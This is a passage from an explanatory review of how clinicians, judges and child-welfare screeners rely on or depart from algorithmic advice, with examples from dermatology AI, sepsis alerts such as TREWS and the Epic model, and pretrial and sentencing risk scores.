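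The physicians learned something about the model's overall accuracy from seeing the right answers. The two versions made the same suggestion for 236 of the photographs. On these, primary-care physicians changed their list in 61% of cases with the improved version and 54% with the standard one. Dermatologists changed theirs in 47% and 40%, respectively. But a physician who saw ten photographs would typically have seen only about three of dark skin, far too few to learn how accurate the model was for that group.

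### How equal accuracy can give unequal benefit

A model's suggestions improve a physician's accuracy when she accepts right ones that correct her mistakes, and reduce it when she gives up right answers for wrong ones:

change in accuracy = (she is wrong and the model is right) × (how often she accepts the correction) − (she is right and the model is wrong) × (how often she gives up her answer)

The physicians made more mistakes on dark skin, so an equally accurate model had slightly more of them to correct. If they had accepted suggestions equally often for both groups, the gap should have narrowed a little.

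The next table illustrates this for 1,000 photographs of each skin tone. The physician's unaided accuracy is close to that of the primary-care physicians. The model is right for 57% of the photographs in each group, and its errors are independent of hers. The acceptance rates are invented. When the model is wrong, she gives up 10% of her right answers.

| | Light skin | Dark skin, equal acceptance | Dark skin, lower acceptance |
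|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the model | 140 | 110 | 110 |
| Mistakes the model could correct | 490 | 507 | 507 |
| Corrections she accepts | 22% | 22% | 12% |
| Mistakes corrected | 108 | 112 | 61 |
| Right answers given up | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Right with the model | 242 | 217 | 166 |

The gap is 30 photographs without the model. It shrinks to 25 if she accepts corrections equally often, and grows to 76 if she accepts fewer on dark skin. A drop of this size in her acceptance rate is enough to produce a gap like the one Groh and colleagues found.

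Two other explanations can account for only part of it. On dark skin, the model might have been right mostly on photographs that physicians already diagnosed correctly, leaving it fewer mistakes to correct. But these physicians were rarely right without the model, so there were few such photographs. Even if the model's and physicians' correct answers overlapped as much as possible on dark skin and as little as possible on light skin, the gap in the example would grow only from 30 to about 40.

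Most of the wider gap probably arose because primary-care physicians made fewer of the model's right suggestions their leading diagnosis when the skin was dark. Wrong suggestions could also have reduced accuracy more on dark skin, but physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the model was wrong, partly because they made few correct diagnoses without the model. The main article does not report acceptance by skin tone, but Groh and colleagues have published the data, so other researchers could check this explanation.

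The layout of the screen also affected whether physicians put a suggestion first. When the button for doing so was at the bottom instead of the top, physicians chose it nine percentage points less often, and primary-care physicians' leading diagnoses were right seven points less often. The researchers randomised the order of the buttons, so it cannot explain the difference between skin tones, but it shows that small changes can affect whether physicians use good advice.

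Groh and colleagues tentatively propose that a model's suggestion prompts physicians to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about what can be ruled out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, typically forms a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may look brown, purple or black on darker skin. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Two-thirds of all the primary-care physicians felt they had too little training in diagnosing non-white patients, compared with a third of dermatologists. These findings make the explanation plausible, but they concern how well physicians diagnosed alone, not how they judged the model's advice.

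Physicians may instead have trusted the model less on dark skin. Audits have found that dermatology models often make systematic errors on dark skin, and a physician who had heard about this might have expected such errors even from a model that didn't make them. The article doesn't mention asking physicians how accurate they thought the model was for each skin tone.

### Three ways to misjudge advice about a group

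A clinician may not notice that the model is weak for a patient group, and so follow its advice there as readily as anywhere else. She may wrongly believe that it is weak for a group, and reject good advice. Or she may know too little about the group to tell good advice from bad, whatever she believes about the model. Researchers cannot distinguish these failures using only the accuracy of the clinician and model together, but each failure should produce a different pattern in which advice she accepts.

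| Failure | Model's accuracy in the group | Right suggestions she accepts | Wrong suggestions she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group not detected | Lower than elsewhere | As many as elsewhere | As many as elsewhere |
| Weakness that is not there | Same as elsewhere | Fewer | Fewer |
| Lack of skill to judge advice | May be the same | Fewer | More |

The JAMA experiment comes closest to showing that clinicians can fail to notice when a model is unreliable for one patient group. Their accuracy fell sharply when they used the biased models, and the heatmaps barely helped. To confirm that they missed the problem, researchers would need to compare how readily the same clinicians followed ratings from the biased and standard models.

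Evidence that clinicians see weaknesses that a model does not have is harder to find. The lay people in the betting game extended some of their distrust to a type of question on which the AI had not got worse. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* cites studies in which patients thought AI less able than a human to take account of their unique characteristics. These were patients' beliefs about AI in general, so they do not show that a clinician would wrongly distrust a model for one patient group.

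The most useful evidence about the primary-care physicians would be how often they accepted wrong suggestions. If they accepted fewer suggestions on dark skin, both right and wrong, they probably distrusted the model there. If they accepted fewer right suggestions but more wrong ones, lack of skill would better explain the pattern. Distrust and lack of skill could also occur together, and their effects on the acceptance of wrong suggestions might then cancel out.

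The remedies also differ. Accurate information about a model's performance in each group could correct a physician's false belief about the model, but could not teach her to recognise a rash. She could still benefit from following the model more often. If primary-care physicians had always made the standard model's suggestion their leading diagnosis, they would have diagnosed the eight main diseases correctly 58% of the time on dark skin and 56% on light skin. However, the model had an easier task, because it chose among nine categories while the physicians had to think of the disease themselves. Groh and colleagues avoided comparing the two directly for this reason. Always following the model would probably work less well in a clinic, where patients have many other diseases.

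No study found so far directly repeats the skin-tone comparison. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but when given wrong advice, they kept a correct answer only 64.6% of the time. The study compared question types and disease categories, but it doesn't show whether the model helped more with some patient groups than with others.

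### Telling clinicians the accuracy for each group

No experiment has turned up that tells clinicians how accurate a model is for each patient group and measures whether they follow it more for the groups where it is more accurate. The closest is *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), in which clinicians tended to follow a model's estimates even before they received information about how its developers had trained and validated it. To spare clinicians from appraising every model themselves, the study recommends that regulators screen models first and that the display warn clinicians when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

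An experiment on disclosure could give all clinicians the same predictions but different information about the model's accuracy. With the model from the worked example, some would learn only that it is 90% accurate overall, and others that it is 95% accurate for most patients and 70% for the rest. If the separate figures help, clinicians who see them should follow the model less than the other clinicians do for the patients with 70% accuracy, and at least as much for those with 95% accuracy. If they follow it less for both groups, the warning about one group has also lowered their trust in the model for the other. The researchers would also need enough patients in each group to estimate its accuracy reliably.

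Even correct figures could mislead a clinician who does not know her own accuracy. In the worked example, the model's 70% accuracy is a reason to ignore it, because the clinician alone is right for 80% of those patients. But a primary-care physician who heard that the skin model was right for 58% of photographs of dark skin might also ignore it, although her own leading diagnosis would be right for only about 11% of them. Some of the clinicians in such an experiment should therefore see their own accuracy for each group next to the model's.

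## Sepsis and deterioration alerts on hospital wards

In the experiments with biased models and skin photographs, each clinician saw a model's advice on a few cases. Clinicians on a hospital ward may see the same alert on every shift for years, and they form their opinion of it through that daily use. Many ward alerts concern sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics reduce the risk of death, so hospitals run models that check patients' records for early signs of sepsis or general deterioration.

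### From score to treatment

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American hospital records software company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital has its own threshold for an alert. Who sees an alert first depends on the system. With Sepsis Watch, for example, a rapid-response nurse reviews the output and passes the case on if necessary, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026).

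The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, shows its alert as an icon next to the patient's name, without interrupting anyone. In the workflow described in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), a nurse can screen the alert first. A physician, or another clinician who can order treatment, then opens a page showing what led to the alert, records whether she believes the patient has sepsis, and decides on treatment.

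An alert can fail because nobody opens it, because a clinician wrongly dismisses it, or because treatment comes late. Opening an alert shows only that the clinician thought it worth checking. Confirming it is stronger evidence that the clinician relied on it, although they might have suspected sepsis without it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model since 2021

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, JAMA Internal Medicine published an external validation, a test on patients whose data the developer had not used. According to Henry and colleagues' summary, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only about one alert in 46 came within 24 hours of sepsis onset.

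Other tests gave very different results. Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version.

Some of the model's apparent skill came from clinicians. It used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a physician who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when it was limited to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when limited to data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An alert that follows a physician's suspicion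 will often match her judgement, but it gives her no new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table shows how the new version performed with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

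| Health system | AUC | Share of visits with sepsis | Precision, per visit | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

On the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. The new version did nearly as well when Wong and colleagues counted only warnings that came before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (AUC 0.80 to 0.90).

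A physician who moved from Michigan to Oregon would find the alerts right twice as often, although the product has the same name and nearly the same AUC in both places. How often an alert is right depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was rare there, so four out of five patients with an alert did not have sepsis.

Precision also depends on what one counts. The figures of 13% to 26% come from counting each hospital visit once. Of the individual scores above the threshold, only 3% to 5% preceded sepsis within 12 hours. If a nurse gets the same false alert four times, a researcher may count only one false alarm. Ward staff could therefore think the alert is less precise than the published figures suggest, even if they remember every alert correctly.

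Clinicians can take little reassurance from the absence of an alert. At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, as did about 2% of those whose score never crossed the threshold.

### How false alarms reduce response

Alert fatigue means that clinicians respond less as alerts, especially false ones, accumulate. Nguyen and colleagues write that high rates of false positives erode trust and make clinicians less responsive. This can happen early. If each alert independently has a 13% chance of being right, there is a 25% chance that a new clinician's first ten alerts will all be false. If each has a 26% chance of being right, that falls to 5%. Some clinicians at a hospital will therefore decide that the alert is useless just because they had an unlucky start, and they may tell their colleagues.

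Each alert takes a few minutes to check. The less likely a clinician thinks an alert is to be right, the less she expects to gain from opening it promptly. Formal models of trust in alerts express this link mathematically. Skipping alerts can be a reasonable use of her time, but if she cannot tell which are correct without opening them, she will skip correct ones too. She also stops finding out which alerts were right, so she may still distrust them after the fault that made them unreliable has been fixed.

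It is easy to find hospitals where staff respond to few sepsis alerts, but harder to separate the causes. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes the low rate to workload and alert fatigue as well as the model. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) found that many trainees at one academic health system considered the existing alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

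In the TREWS data, clinicians were 6% less likely to record a verdict on a new alert within three hours when their unit had had an unusually high number of alerts in the previous 24 hours. The comparison adjusted for the number of new admissions, so general busyness is a less likely explanation. But it counted both correct and false alerts, so it shows an effect of alert volume, not of false alarms in particular.

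Hospitals can raise the threshold, reserve interruptions for the highest scores, or suppress alerts for patients already under treatment. A higher threshold usually improves precision but misses more patients. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low.

### Which TREWS alerts clinicians accepted

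TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020 and raised alerts on 31,591. Clinicians eventually recorded a verdict on 89% of these, and on 73% within three hours. In studies of other systems, clinicians typically responded to 6% to 45% of alerts.

Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they judged. Henry and colleagues later identified sepsis cases from the records, and by that standard 25% of all alerts were right. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they judged on patients with sepsis (5,388 of 7,603) and 25% of those on other patients (5,256 of 20,640).

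So clinicians were selective, though perhaps less than these figures suggest, because the standard depended partly on orders that the same clinicians had placed, such as those showing that they suspected an infection. Dismissing an alert for a patient with sepsis was not always a mistake, because clinicians had to judge whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients may have developed it later.

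The next table shows how response varied among patients with sepsis. A risk ratio of 1.20 means the response was 20% more likely when the condition held, after adjustment for the other factors. The dismissals include only alerts for patients who then needed a substantial course of antibiotics, so these patients very probably had a serious infection.

| Condition | Verdict within three hours | Dismissal of the alert |
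|---|---|---|
| Patient over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| At most one of three key signs of sepsis | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Above-average severity of acute illness | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| Many alerts in the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Alert between 3 pm and 11 pm | 0.98 | 1.20 |

Clinicians opened alerts about equally often for all these kinds of patient, but dismissed more of them when the patient lacked the usual signs of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. Alerts could help most with these patients, because clinicians are less likely to recognise their sepsis unaided. Whether clinicians relied on the alerts too little also depends on how many were false. If TREWS was much less precise for the severely ill, dismissing more of those alerts might have been sensible.

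Emergency clinicians were 22% more likely than others to promptly record a judgement on a TREWS alert, and much less likely to dismiss an alert on a patient with sepsis (unadjusted risk ratio 0.39). Clinicians who had judged another TREWS alert in the past 30 days were also 22% more likely to respond promptly. Henry and colleagues suggest that familiarity may have built trust, but clinicians who are inclined to answer alerts would tend to answer both the earlier alert and the new one.

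### How TREWS earned its reputation

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of the five hospitals between October 2018 and April 2019. Clinicians said they had come to understand the system by watching what it did in different situations and with different types of patient. Many had started using it because a colleague or head of department recommended it, or because they had read how the developers built and tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the validation patients resembled those in the department.

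All of the clinicians preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous, rule-based alert. The old alert kept firing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear, and one physician found its repeated prompts for a blood test "irritating". It often matched what clinicians already knew, but this did not make them trust it. TREWS may also have benefited from the comparison, since clinicians used to a poor alert are likely to think well of a moderately good one.

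Most of the clinicians could not explain how TREWS differed from a set of rules, and some wrongly believed it only checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits. The clinicians did not think understanding its reasoning in a particular case would change their decisions. Being able to check the alert at the bedside seems to have mattered more. At the clinicians' request, the developers had delayed each alert until there was a sign of organ dysfunction, which reduced the advance warning but gave physicians evidence they could verify.

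Clinicians discounted the system where they thought it lacked information, since they could see and talk to the patient. When they disagreed with an alert, they followed their own judgement. Several also worried that colleagues would let such tools make their decisions. These views come from a single hospital where use was already high, so they are better evidence of how an alert succeeds than of why other alerts fail.

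### Trust that clinicians report for different patients

A survey of 57 acute care clinicians found that their stated trust in AI differed widely between kinds of patient. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, asked staff at Emory Healthcare, mostly from intensive care and emergency medicine, how far they would trust AI in four situations. For a stable ward patient, 75% said they would trust it somewhat or strongly, compared with 47% for a deteriorating ward patient, 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care and 44% for an emergency patient without a diagnosis. The last three figures did not differ significantly from one another.

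These percentages measure the trust respondents reported in hypothetical situations, not the accuracy of any model. Only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice, so most respondents' answers cannot reflect experience with a clinical model. Nobody knows how many clinicians saw the invitation, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

The survey fits the TREWS data on severely ill patients, for whom clinicians dismissed more alerts. It fits less well for emergency departments, where TREWS users responded most readily. The new Epic model also performed better in the two health systems where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Clinicians may be wary of AI for emergency patients in general but still use a particular alert that has worked well for them.

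Darla and colleagues propose that hospitals test AI first on less severely ill patients, where clinicians trust it most, and then extend it to sicker ones. Clinicians might accept it more easily this way, and mistakes could do less harm. But sepsis is presumably rarer among stable patients, so a larger share of alerts would be false even if the model had the same sensitivity and specificity, and clinicians might lose trust in it before it was used on sicker patients. The clinicians' views were also not entirely consistent. When five of them discussed a case of septic shock, they were more open to AI for complicated decisions, such as which drugs to use to raise blood pressure, than for routine first steps.

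### When treatment hides a correct alert

Henry and colleagues asked their interviewees what would convince them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared. Suggestions included evidence from clinical trials and the experience of dismissing an alert, then seeing the patient diagnosed with sepsis. That experience is memorable, but a clinician who acts on a correct alert may have nothing similar to remember.

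Suppose 40 of 100 alerts are right, meaning that those 40 patients will deteriorate without prompt treatment. If clinicians treat all 100 promptly and this prevents half of the deteriorations, 20 patients deteriorate. The other 20 recover and look just like false alarms. Judged by what happened afterwards, the alert was right 20 times out of 100, although its true precision was 40%. In general:

apparent precision = p × (1 − r × e)

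Suppose an alert has a true precision of 40%, meaning that 40% of its alerts are for patients who would deteriorate without prompt treatment, and that prompt treatment prevents half of these deteriorations. The apparent precision, which is the share of alerts followed by deterioration, is then 20% if clinicians act promptly on every correct alert, 30% if they act on half, and 40% if they act on none. The alert therefore looks most accurate where clinicians ignore it. An alert with a true precision of only 25% would look better where clinicians ignore it than the 40% alert does where they respond to every alert.

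Patients whose alerts were ignored therefore provide different evidence from those who were treated. Their outcomes show what happens without prompt treatment, but clinicians tend to ignore the alerts they find least convincing. In the next example, clinicians treat 50 of the 100 patients and choose fairly well which ones to treat.

| | Alerts | Right alerts | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
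| Treated promptly | 50 | 30 | 15 (30%) |
| Ignored | 50 | 10 | 10 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 40 | 25 (25%) |

The observed precision differs from the true precision of 40% in each group and in the two combined. Prompt treatment prevented 15 of the 30 deteriorations that would otherwise have occurred in the treated group, but someone who compared the first two rows might conclude that it was harmful, because the treated patients still deteriorated more often.

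Hospital records can make alerts look more or less accurate than they are. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if there was organ dysfunction and a clinician had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A false alert can prompt a clinician to do both, and if the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the alert will count as correct. A correct alert will count as false if the clinician ignores it and the patient never gets antibiotics.

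Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the switch added little distortion. However, both versions triggered alerts, so the comparison cannot show what the records would have looked like without any. The best solution, they write, would have been to run both models without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Even that would not have removed the whole problem, because clinicians also treat patients they suspect of having sepsis without being alerted.

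### Why prompt responders are hard to compare with late ones

A 2022 Nature Medicine study of patient outcomes at the five TREWS hospitals, by Roy Adams and others, has a similar difficulty. It compared patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* summarises the results as lower mortality, shorter organ failure and more timely antibiotics in the first group. It calls the study a trial, but the researchers did not randomise which alerts clinicians would confirm.

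Henry and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for the time to the first antibiotic order in 3,775 patients with sepsis. The median time was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician promptly confirmed the alert. Part of this difference is almost inevitable, because the other group included patients whose clinician had dismissed the alert, and a physician who does not believe that a patient has sepsis will order antibiotics later with or without an alert. When the researchers compared patients whose alert was promptly confirmed or dismissed with those whose alert was not, the difference was 1.12 hours.

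Differences in mortality are open to confounding, because something else could explain both a quick confirmation and a good outcome. Suppose 10% of patients with obvious sepsis die, compared with 20% of those whose sepsis is hard to recognise. Suppose also that clinicians tend to confirm the obvious cases sooner, so that these make up 80% of the prompt group and 40% of the late group. Then 12% of the prompt group and 16% of the late group would die even if the speed of response had no effect.

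Both studies adjusted for how ill patients were and how they presented, which removes some of this bias. However, the clinicians interviewed stressed how much they learn at the bedside that is not available to the system, and researchers cannot adjust for unrecorded information. A prompt response may also be a sign of a well-staffed unit or an attentive physician, whose patients would do better in any case. The bias could be in the opposite direction if clinicians responded faster to the sickest patients, but at these hospitals they dismissed more alerts on the severely ill.

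The comparison also leaves out patients who did not have sepsis. Clinicians confirmed 5,256 alerts on patients whose records did not identify them as having sepsis, and some of these patients may have received unnecessary antibiotics. Henry and colleagues had no measure of this overprescription. They disclose that two of them and Johns Hopkins were entitled to revenue from a company that had licensed the technology.

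Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action*, a letter about emergency departments, that hospitals should judge alerts by whether they change care safely, without increasing overtreatment. The letter cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality. To measure how much of such a benefit comes from the alert, a hospital could show it for some randomly chosen patients and hide it for others, then compare outcomes for everyone in the two groups, including patients whose alerts nobody opened.

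## Judges and child-welfare screeners who depart from a risk score

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial in which a judge saw a risk score for some randomly chosen defendants and decided without it for the rest. The same kind of trial would show what a sepsis alert contributes. Courts and child-welfare offices also record the recommendation based on a score and the official's decision. Researchers can use these records to compare people with the same score, who often got different decisions.

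### One judge, with and without the score

At a first hearing, soon after an arrest, a judge sets the terms for releasing the defendant until trial. These may be a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or cash bail, which requires one and leaves defendants who cannot pay in jail. The Wisconsin judge's score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for nine risk factors. A fixed formula turned the score into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

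*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, found that showing the PSA to the judge had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but it had little effect on racial differences.

The judge took some notice of the advice. In the team's later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the PSA and about 76% with it. The share of defendants who got cash bail stayed at about a quarter, so the advice affected which defendants got it more than how many did. If seeing the PSA never led the judge to reject a recommendation they would otherwise have matched, it led them to switch to the recommendation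 in roughly a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements, because nobody learns how a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved outside. Random assignment avoids part of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and the judge gives signature bonds to 750 of them. In the half without the score, 150 of the 750 miss court or commit a crime, compared with 140 in the half with it.

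The judge has then made ten fewer errors of leniency. Ten more of the people who got signature bonds also behaved well (610 against 600). Both halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so ten fewer of them faced cash bail needlessly. Total errors fell by 20, which can be calculated without knowing how the other 250 would have behaved.

In the real trial, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without them. The recommendations also included unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. This judge therefore seems to have been right, on average, to depart from them, although another judge might not be.

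### Black and white defendants with the same score in Kentucky

Kentucky was among the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, according to The Intercept (2020). Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the effects of the state telling judges what to do with the result.

A pretrial officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each defendant, added up the points and phoned the judge. The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so Albright used them as a comparison group and measured how much more judges changed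 their treatment of the other defendants after the law took effect.

Before the law, about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants avoided money bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants. The estimated difference in effect was 8.0 points (standard error 3.5). This difference appeared between white and Black defendants with identical scores, who had shown no consistent gap before the law.

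If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to be given money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges: those who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer significant. It therefore doesn't show that judges trusted the score less for Black defendants.

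An invented example shows how this can happen. One judge follows the recommendation for 60% of defendants of either race, and 5% of her defendants are Black. Another judge follows it for 30% of defendants of either race, and 35% of his defendants are Black. If each decides 1,000 cases, the recommendation benefits 48% of the white defendants and 34% of the Black defendants, although neither judge treats the two groups differently.

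It is unclear why the judges differed. Judges whose share of Black defendants was ten percentage points higher responded to the recommendation by about four points less, and neither the judges' experience nor local crime rates explained this. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether the county was rural. The findings on race come from a working paper, and the 2025 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* has no section on them.

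### Following advice for protection

From June 2011, the Kentucky law set out what judges should do with a defendant's risk level. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%. Judges could already hear the risk level before the change, and the method of calculating it stayed the same, so the increase suggests that they were responding to more than the prediction.

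Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. In her model, which treats the costs as damage to the judge's reputation, the judge sets money bail when

p × M > d × J

Here p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released, and M is how much the judge wants to avoid either outcome. The variable d is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and J is how much the judge wants to avoid jailing someone.

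Suppose p is 20%, d is 60%, M is 4 and J is 1. The left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.6, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, M may fall to 2. The left side is then 0.4, and the defendant goes free without paying, even though the judge still estimates the risk at 20%. In a county where the recommendation protects the judge less and M falls only to 3.5, the left side is 0.7 and the same defendant still has to pay. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may feel less protected, which would fit the pattern by race, but her data do not measure how protected they felt.

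The law also made discussion of the risk level compulsory rather than optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the rest, she estimates that the recommendation had an effect of 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Defendants charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors also gained about 15 points, although judges can hardly have learned anything new from hearing that these defendants were low risk.

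*Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (techyes, 2024) reports research by Esthappan in which judges said they often deferred to the risk score when a charge seemed to result from poverty or addiction. They deferred because such charges seemed to pose little danger to the public, so a mistake would do little harm to their reputation. This suggests that judges may follow a score most readily when its accuracy matters least to them.

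Even with this protection, judges still set money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that if judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Judges in Virginia see a risk score when they sentence some people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the checklist that produces the score, which the state introduced in July 2002. It covered people with no violent convictions whom the sentencing guidelines would normally send to jail or prison. The state set a cutoff meant to pick out the 25% with the lowest risk. For anyone below it, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an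 alternative such as probation.

The recommendation influenced sentences. Defendants just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one.

Age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get higher risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the tool changed sentences for defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it.

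| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Judges' discretion prevented about three-quarters of the extra punishment that young people would have received if judges had followed the tool. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge can therefore accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still not want to send him to prison. Stevenson and Doleac do not regard this leniency as a failure to predict reoffending.

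Overreliance and underreliance are poor terms for a sentencing decision, because a new conviction three years later does not prove that a lenient sentence was wrong. The later version of the article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes judges' departures from the risk score as "suggestive of alternative objectives". It finds that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

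There were also reasons to doubt the tool. Judges saw how defendants ranked but not their chance of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better model, but it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. They found no robust evidence that the tool had reduced crime, and its influence on sentences seemed to fade over time. General doubt about the tool would not explain why judges were especially lenient with young defendants. Judges may have doubted young defendants' scores in particular, and the sentences alone cannot rule out this explanation.

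Some of these departures, including some of the leniency towards young people, probably came from prosecutors rather than judges. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while they negotiated.

The tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges there were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. Differences between judges explained most of the gap in Kentucky, but they less easily explain unequal treatment within the same courts.

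### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

In the court studies, the scores were as their designers intended, and the open question was why officials departed from them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a setting where some scores were wrong in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A model scores each report from 1 to 20, and workers need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating the reports with the highest scores.

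A technical fault made the system miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so workers sometimes saw an incorrect score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, and the fault affected neither. If the system had miscounted a family's earlier contacts with the county, the records still showed the right number. The mammogram readers who followed planted errors could check a suggestion only against the image.

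This information would have helped less with other kinds of error. A worker can notice that a score doesn't match the family's history. But if the model's inputs are correct and it has learned to give one of them too much weight, the worker will find no mismatch between the inputs and the records. The clinicians who saw a model diagnose pneumonia in everyone over 80 faced this second kind of error.

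The workers could also have produced this result without recognising wrong scores. A worker who never looks at the score and decides from the records alone might agree with 75% of correct scores, because those scores come from the same records. She might agree with only 50% of badly wrong scores, which have much less to do with the records. She would then depart from the badly wrong scores twice as often as from the correct ones.

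Workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they did not ignore it completely. Comparing reports with the same correct score but different displayed scores would show how much the wrong scores misled them. If workers investigated more often when the displayed score was too high, the size of the increase would show how much they relied on it.

The researchers measured accuracy against the score the model should have shown, which is itself only an estimate of the risk to the child. A worker who departed from a wrong score was therefore closer to the score the model should have shown, but not necessarily closer to the actual risk.

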